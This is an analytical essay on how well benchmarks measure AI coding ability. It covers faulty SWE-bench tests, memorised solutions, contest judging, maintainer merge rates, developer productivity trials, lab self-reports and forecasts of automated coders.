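When an agent rebuilds an existing program, the original program defines correct behavior. The hidden tests in an ordinary repository task are a less reliable standard, because a developer wrote them to check one particular change and the benchmark uses them to judge every other attempt at the same issue.

### Tasks that correct code can fail

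In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks, about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable person.

That percentage applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI selected because o3 had failed on them. Faulty tests help cause such failures, so the selection favored tasks with faulty tests. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. o3 reliably solved the 362 tasks outside the audit, so those tasks are possible, but their tests may be too lenient. An audit of failures would not show that.

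In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. In one of them, pylint-4551, a user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developer who added this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it, so a solution that draws correct diagrams with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

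In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the task description leaves out. In sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, it misses the answer 0 in cases such as `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where 0 is correct because both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are divisible by 17. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues in the same function. The tests cover all three, but the model is given only this one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

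OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. The estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures and leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

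Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, OpenAI found misleading instructions and tests that check too little. Instructions would be misleading if, for example, they asked for an error message where the tests expect an empty result. Tests that check too little accept incomplete work. In the Sphinx example, SWE-Llama's faulty patch would have passed if the hidden test had tried only the setting True. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

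Models can pass some broken tasks. The best reported score on Pro, 80.3%, amounts to 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56. It may have guessed the unstated details, benefited from weak tests or remembered the original solutions.

OpenAI has an interest in these results, because faulty tests give it an excuse for its own models' failures, and METR notes that Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI helped to create Verified, and it withdrew its recommendation of Pro after the second audit, so both times it was criticising its own earlier judgement. Anyone can check the published examples from Verified against the public code, but the overall percentages are harder to check because they depend on how severe a fault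 must be for a task to count as broken.

By contrast, an independent METR study had project maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the Verified tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could still be as high as 19%. METR did not choose the patches at random, and a maintainer may turn down a working patch for its style. Many of the failed attempts at those 82 tasks may have been wrong anyway, since a faulty test can also reject incorrect code.

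### Solutions that models remember

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one task, django-14725, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned such a parameter and correctly placed it around Django 4.1. If all 31 successes came from memory, then memory added 6.2 points to the model's score.

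To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 knew the task and its solution, and had 15 turns to draw the solution out without giving it away. The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of the Django username task. It reproduced the change from `$` to `\Z`, with the right file and line numbers, and most of the issue.
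- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It produced the original fix. Most of that fix follows from the hint, but the original also checks for a missing password, which the hint does not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so an agent working on the task would have seen them anyway.

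OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models had memorized. It found fewer and milder cases of memorization in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count the tasks in Verified that models could recall. They showed each model a task's number and a few pieces of the issue, then revealed more pieces one at a time, while human experts checked the answers for details the model had not yet been shown. Every model tested recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and actual code from the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named a file or function that needed changing, which someone who knows the project could often work out.

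In an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2025), which *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites, models named the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark. Much of the apparent recall is therefore probably good guessing.

To test whether recall raises scores, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues; renamed files, classes and functions; reordered definitions; and rewrote code near the fault without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same.

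| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The new names caused most of the drop. On their own they lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most two. The agents also took more steps, using over 80% of the extra ones to explore the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

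Odd names could make code harder to read even for a model that had never seen the project. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 tasks. This result is reassuring but weak evidence, because the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same loss here would have been only four or five tasks, a difference small enough to be masked by random variation. A model can also remember how Django is organised without remembering a particular fix. Working Django developers have that knowledge too, so it makes a score misleading mainly when the score is used to predict performance on unfamiliar projects.

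*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines which fixes a model could have seen in training. It gives the model the beginnings of rare lines from a repository and counts how often the model completes them exactly, which indicates whether the repository was in its training data. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about nine times in ten.

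When Wu and colleagues removed contaminated tasks, the ten best submissions to Verified lost more than 20% of their resolve rate on tasks of one to four hours. By OpenAI's time estimates, only about 45 tasks in Verified take more than an hour, so this result rests on few examples. The remaining tasks may also be harder, because their fixes came from code that developers later rewrote. The loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to newer models generalising better.

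Companies have begun to adjust their own scores. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening Verified and Pro for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged problems from its headline results. These scores are not strictly comparable with scores on the full benchmarks.

### Fresh repository tasks

New tasks avoid the problem if their fixes did not exist when the model was in training. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, with one scaffold and five runs per model:

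| Model | Verified | Fresh tasks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

Every model did worse on the fresh tasks, but these had also been screened differently. People screened the tasks in Verified, while a language model screened the fresh ones, and its judgements of the tests matched human judgements only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that some of the fresh tasks may be unsolvable from the issue alone. If a third of them were, the March version of DeepSeek-V3 would fall from 39.7% to about 26% even without contamination.

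However, unsolvable tasks should reduce every model's score by roughly the same proportion, whereas the actual reductions range from 18% to 46%. The later version of DeepSeek-V3 also gained 4.5 points over the earlier one on Verified but nothing on the fresh tasks, although the margin of error there leaves room for a gain of two or three points. Contamination probably explains part of the fall, but these results cannot show how much.

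### Weak judges and old problems in contests

Contest benchmarks have the same two weaknesses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AetherCode* that many of them replace the contest's own tests with substitutes, often made by randomly changing existing inputs. In the workshop exercise, a program that stores totals in 32 bits would pass a set of small random inputs, and so would one that needs 40 billion steps on the largest input. Substitute tests can also reject correct programs. Many tests in the CodeContests collection break the problem's own rules, such as limits on input size, so correct solutions fail.

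Wang, Chen and colleagues measure a set of tests by two rates:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct programs that pass}}{\text{all correct programs}} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that fail}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

AetherCode is a benchmark of 456 problems from the ICPC, national olympiads and similar contests, and its tests were checked against more than 30,000 human solutions. An AI system wrote the first tests, and people corrected the programs that checked the inputs. These tests passed every correct solution and rejected 89.9% of the wrong ones. Then 67 experienced contestants wrote more tests, which raised the rejection rate to 100% while still passing every correct solution. The contestants worked from the same solutions used to measure these rates, so the tests could still miss a new kind of mistake.

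Tests that reject only 89.9% of wrong programs would distort scores considerably. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 35.5% of the AetherCode problems in a single attempt, and GPT-4o solved 4.4%. If one in ten of their wrong programs had passed, they would have scored about 42% and 14%, and the difference between them would have shrunk from eightfold to threefold. Repeated submissions would increase the distortion. If each wrong program passed or failed independently, a system that submitted ten different ones would have a 66% chance of getting at least one accepted, though programs that share a mistake would tend to fail together.

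CodeElo avoids substitute tests by submitting each program to Codeforces, where professional problem-setters wrote the tests. Wang and colleagues object that Codeforces forbids automated access to its judge and limits how often anyone can submit. Their own tests can run anywhere, but they don't draw on the problem-setters' expert work.

Old contest problems are likely to be in training data, often with published solutions. Some benchmarks use problems from as far back as 2011. On AetherCode, all the models scored lower on the 56 problems from 2025 than on the 400 from 2024. The score for o4-mini-high fell from 35.8% to 32.6%, and the score for the small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 11.1% to 2.7%. The drop could be due to contamination, or the 2025 problems could have been harder.

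A live contest removes most of these doubts. The organisers write new problems, keep them secret until the start, and judge people and machines with the same tests. A problem may still resemble an older one, but that helps human contestants as well. So although contamination and weak judges may have inflated some scores on contest benchmarks, they cannot explain OpenAI's victory at AtCoder in 2026 or NVIDIA's run during that year's IOI. Repository work has no equivalent event in which agents and engineers receive the same unseen issues at the same time and maintainers judge the results.

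### Passing changes that maintainers would not merge

In August 2025, METR compared test results with its own reviews of an agent's work. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

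Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how often passing code is acceptable. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that all four would fall short. Their faults are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not perform its main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing change, a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

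One of the tasks was to write a function that cuts up a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several codes counts as one. The tests only run the function on strings and compare the results, so they cannot detect that the documentation is missing.

A larger study followed in March 2026, for which METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The pull requests came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main analysis, METR counted every pull request that failed the tests as rejected. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

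Maintainers do not always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged, into the changes under review. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treats this as the highest rate anyone could expect and divides the models' results by it, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

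After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. If the true acceptance rate for human work were 55%, the adjusted difference would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the difference would be about 30 points.

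Maintainers rejected some changes for style and project conventions, but they also found changes that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons changed over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes had functional errors. Claude Opus 4 produced working but poorly written code for many tasks that earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

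METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5's horizons were 39 and 2 minutes. Most tasks in Verified are short and similar in length, so the exact values are unreliable, but the horizon based on maintainers' decisions was shorter for all five models.

### Whether merge rates are improving more slowly

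METR found that adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The evidence for this difference in growth is much weaker than the evidence for the difference in level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference in growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

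*Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same data to make a stronger claim, that models had not become better at programming for over a year. It leaves out one model at a time and predicts that model's merge rate from the others. A flat line had a lower average squared error than METR's rising line, 0.0100 against 0.0129.

Five models cannot support that inference. With so few points, a flat line can easily beat a sloped one even when the real trend is upward, because omitting any one point changes the slope a lot. Readers also objected that the sample mixes companies' top models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5, which many users considered a clear advance. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* makes the same point about missing models. It also quotes a reply by Joel Becker, a co-author of the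 study, that even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take 8 to 16 months. But this assumes that the horizon based on maintainers' reviews grows as fast as the one based on tests, which the study could not establish.

METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, while a human contributor normally revises a change after review, as happened with the Django username fix. Better instructions about a project's conventions might also have prevented many rejections. The study measures how often maintainers would accept a first draft that passes the tests. A fair comparison with people would measure how long agents and people each take to produce an accepted change.

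### The net effect on the gap

These errors can be combined into a rough estimate for Verified. Suppose a model scores 80.9%, the best result at the time of OpenAI's audit, and passes 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have done. Leaving those 82 tasks out gives 373 successes in 418, or 89%. Two further adjustments start from that figure:

| Standard | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Tests, all 500 tasks | 80.9% |
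| Tests, faulty tasks left out | 89% |
| The same, in a disguised repository | 75% to 83% |
| The same as the second row, with maintainers' approval | 52% |

The third row subtracts the 6 to 14 points that models lost in Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiment. The last row assumes that maintainers approve 58% of passing changes after adjustment, the average implied by METR's figures. That average comes from models from 2024 and 2025, so it may be too low for a model that scores 80.9%. The corrections also come from different models and overlapping sets of tasks, and could easily be off by ten points.

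When tests alone determined the score, faulty tasks lowered results on SWE-bench Verified by about eight points, and memorised solutions raised them by a similar or somewhat larger amount. These errors roughly cancel, so they did not create the gap between live contests and Verified or hide much of it. On SWE-bench Pro, broken tasks are more common and memorisation seems rarer, so the original scores probably exaggerated the gap.

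Requiring maintainers' approval changes the estimate far more and widens the gap. But it adds a requirement that contests do not have. A winning contest program, like the workshop solution, may have one-letter variable names, no documentation and no tests, and a maintainer would probably send it back too.

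## Studies of developers, firms and AI laboratories at work

A code change that maintainers would merge is useful at work only if it saves somebody time or ends up in software that people use. Workplace studies measure four quantities: code written, tasks completed, products released and work done without a human. These can change by very different amounts. *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI* (Daniotti, 2025) uses more than 30 million commits (recorded sets of code changes) to estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' output of code contributions by only 3.6%.

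### A randomised trial with experienced developers

The strongest evidence on tasks completed comes from a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

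The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When developers were allowed to use AI, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because they had defined each task before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting a task into several pull requests.

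Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that would take 120 minutes without AI took about 143 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Dividing the raw averages gives a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. The main estimate corrects for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take.

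Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the models' failure to use unwritten knowledge about a project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. This fits METR's earlier finding that the time outside contractors took on a task predicted models' success better than the time maintainers took. The study had only 16 developers, so comparisons within the sample are only suggestive.

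The slowdown is surprising because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. METR reviewed the model's changes to two of the trial's projects and estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each one acceptable. That is little more than half the maintainers' average time, so starting from the model's draft should have saved time. These rough estimates leave out the time a developer spends writing prompts, waiting, and deciding whether to keep a draft. Developers in the trial also often worked alongside the AI instead of waiting for a finished draft.

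### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI.

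Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose this developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI would cut to 2 hours. AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to 22, but the experiment would find no effect if the developer submitted only the first ten tasks.

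METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR believes its figures probably understate the benefit of AI and that developers gained more from it in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large gain. The follow-up is good evidence that the 19% slowdown no longer applies to current tools, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how much faster developers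 now work.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

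That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using it at different times. Suppose a developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests a month after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use has not changed go from 20 to 24. The first has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the others by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. In its preferred form, the model also allows the effect to grow with use:

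$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \mu_t + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opens in month *t*, α is the developer's usual level, and μ is the effect of anything that affects all developers that month. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, *C* is the number of lines AI has written for the developer up to the previous month, and ε is the error term. Starting to use AI adds 0.11 on the log scale, an increase of about 12%. At the usage levels of April 2026, accumulated use adds about 0.27 more. The two effects together multiply the number of pull requests by e^0.38, or about 1.46.

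In the model, the remaining factor of 1.43 (1.46 × 1.43 = 2.09) comes from changes that affected the whole company. Some of these changes may also come from AI, such as better models that reached everyone at once. The true effect could also be smaller than 1.46, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, which may explain part of the link with accumulated use. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with people who have not yet started using AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. But with those methods, gains from longer use may be counted as general changes over time.

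The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, although a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features both increased faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the additional work, and the code in a larger pull request may just be wordier. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, even though they took longer.

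Review was the main strain on the organisation. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

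After allowing for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. GitHub Copilot, an older tool, had a similar side effect. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* reports that it raised code contributions to projects by 5.9% but also raised the time people spent on coordination by 8%.

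Less human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality at the company. Developers later reversed about the same share of merged changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company set no per-person limit on spending on AI tools, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and his colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper bound on what most companies can expect.

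### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the progress from completed pull requests to products among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own and return a pull request.

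Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who started using a tool with another who had been about equally active at the same time one year earlier. Comparing with the previous year matters because many developers who appear not to use AI in public projects may use it privately. A burst of work could still look like an effect of AI, since people may try a new tool just as they begin a big project. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects.

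The table shows average activity after a developer has adopted all three generations, relative to activity before:

| Measure | Activity after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so they don't show how much the total grew. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55% but the total rises by only 11%. This matters here because less active developers had larger percentage gains.

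Demirer and colleagues explain the falling gains with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and further effort, such as reviewing or making design decisions. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1 - \theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

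In this formula, θ measures how much the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, 2.8 times as much earlier output raises the stage's own output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. Even a perfect code-writing model would then add little to output unless AI or additional people also took over the later work.

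The value of σ comes from the same falling gains that the model is supposed to explain, so it is not independent evidence that human effort is the bottleneck. Gains would also shrink if much of the additional code were padding or abandoned experiments. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes monthly may put twice as much into each version without publishing more often. Most developers in the sample also had no earlier releases to compare with, so the releases row of the table covers far fewer people than the other rows.

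Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where users find software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, except on SourceForge, where it changed little. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Even excellent software can go unused if people don't need another app, so this result is weak evidence about models' programming ability.

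The data cover only public projects and those marketplaces, so any improvement in software that companies build for their own use would not appear in these figures.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have better access to their own agents' work than outside researchers do, and more reason to present it favourably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices.

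Running time does not measure completed work, because four agents that each spend a day on the same failed idea count as much as four that succeed. OpenAI also reports that researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but notes that its computing power has grown too, which would allow more experiments even with the same agents.

Its data on individual tasks are better evidence of what agents can do without help. An AI classifier uses records of agents' work to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to assess whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

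If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks and people intervened in 55% of the successes, the agents would complete only about 32% of the tasks alone. METR's time horizons count only tasks that a model completes alone, so OpenAI's success rates cannot serve as time horizons. However, a researcher may intervene to supply a detail that the original request left out, which is not a sign of weakness in the agent. OpenAI also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may be harder or vaguer than the rest.

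OpenAI says that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI measured this by its own metrics. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce.

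Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a productivity gain of 50%, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Such reports call for caution, because the developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's engineers had newer tools, so they may well have been right, but a survey cannot confirm it. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and they cannot be compared because one is a gain in productivity as engineers perceive it and the other is 3.1 workdays of agent running time. Neither figure shows how much work the agents did alone.

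### Model ability and the organisation of work

Each of the four quantities can rise without a more capable model, or stay flat despite one:

| Quantity | Could rise without a more capable model | Could stay flat despite a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Wordier code, more discarded attempts | The better model writes shorter code |
| Tasks completed | Smaller tasks, lighter review | Reviewers have no time |
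| Products released | More trivial apps | Fixed release dates, little demand |
| Work done without a human | Easier tasks, looser approval rules | Company rules require a person's approval |

AI's effect varied with the kind of code, which is the best evidence in these studies that a gap in ability remains. At the company in He and colleagues' study, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects the estimate was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers in METR's trial also worked on old, large projects, and they became slower with AI. Models seem to help less where a change depends on years of earlier decisions. Repository tasks capture this dependence only partly, and contest problems do not involve it. But the newer projects at the company also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause.

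Delays in reviewing AI-written code depend on both the AI model's ability and how a company organises its work. A company can shorten them by hiring reviewers or relaxing its rules, without any change in the AI model. But people review the code because they cannot yet rely on it, and code from a more reliable AI model would need less checking. In Demirer and colleagues' model, greater reliability lets each hour of human review cover more AI output.

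A company could separate these effects by giving every team the same agents and randomly assigning extra reviewers to some teams. If those teams released much more software of the same quality, a shortage of reviewers had been holding them back. If the reviewers instead sent most of the additional changes back for repair, the limit would be the quality of the agents' work.

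## Forecasts of autonomous software engineering

Forecasters estimate when agents could take over a company's programming by extending the trend in an existing measure to a level they judge sufficient. Most of these measures come from tidy tasks that a program can score, but the sufficient level has to reflect ordinary work in large codebases. Forecasters have to allow for that difference, and how they do so can move the estimated date by years.

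### What would count as an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it as a scenario in which coding agents improve gradually through 2026, become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and bring about superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario's coding milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI company's research programming faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

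The group's later forecasts use a somewhat weaker milestone, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the definition compares AI alone with people alone, fast and cheap agents could qualify even if they did some tasks worse than an engineer. But they would have to cover every kind of task, so excelling at self-contained problems would not be enough.

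In November 2026, OpenAI published its researchers' answers when asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An automated coder would be worth as much as all of a company's software engineers. The comparison is rough because the question was hypothetical and a team may include people who write little code, but these researchers apparently did not think their agents were close to that level.

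### Time horizons near the ceiling of the tests

Most forecasts start from METR's time horizons. In January 2026, METR re-estimated them with a larger set of 228 tasks, which gave the first five rows below. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
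| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 h | 0.5 to 1.8 h |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2 to 3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0 to 8.0 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12.2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | – |

In the January analysis, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Changing the task set raised the estimated horizon for GPT-5 by 55%, lowered the one for a later version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

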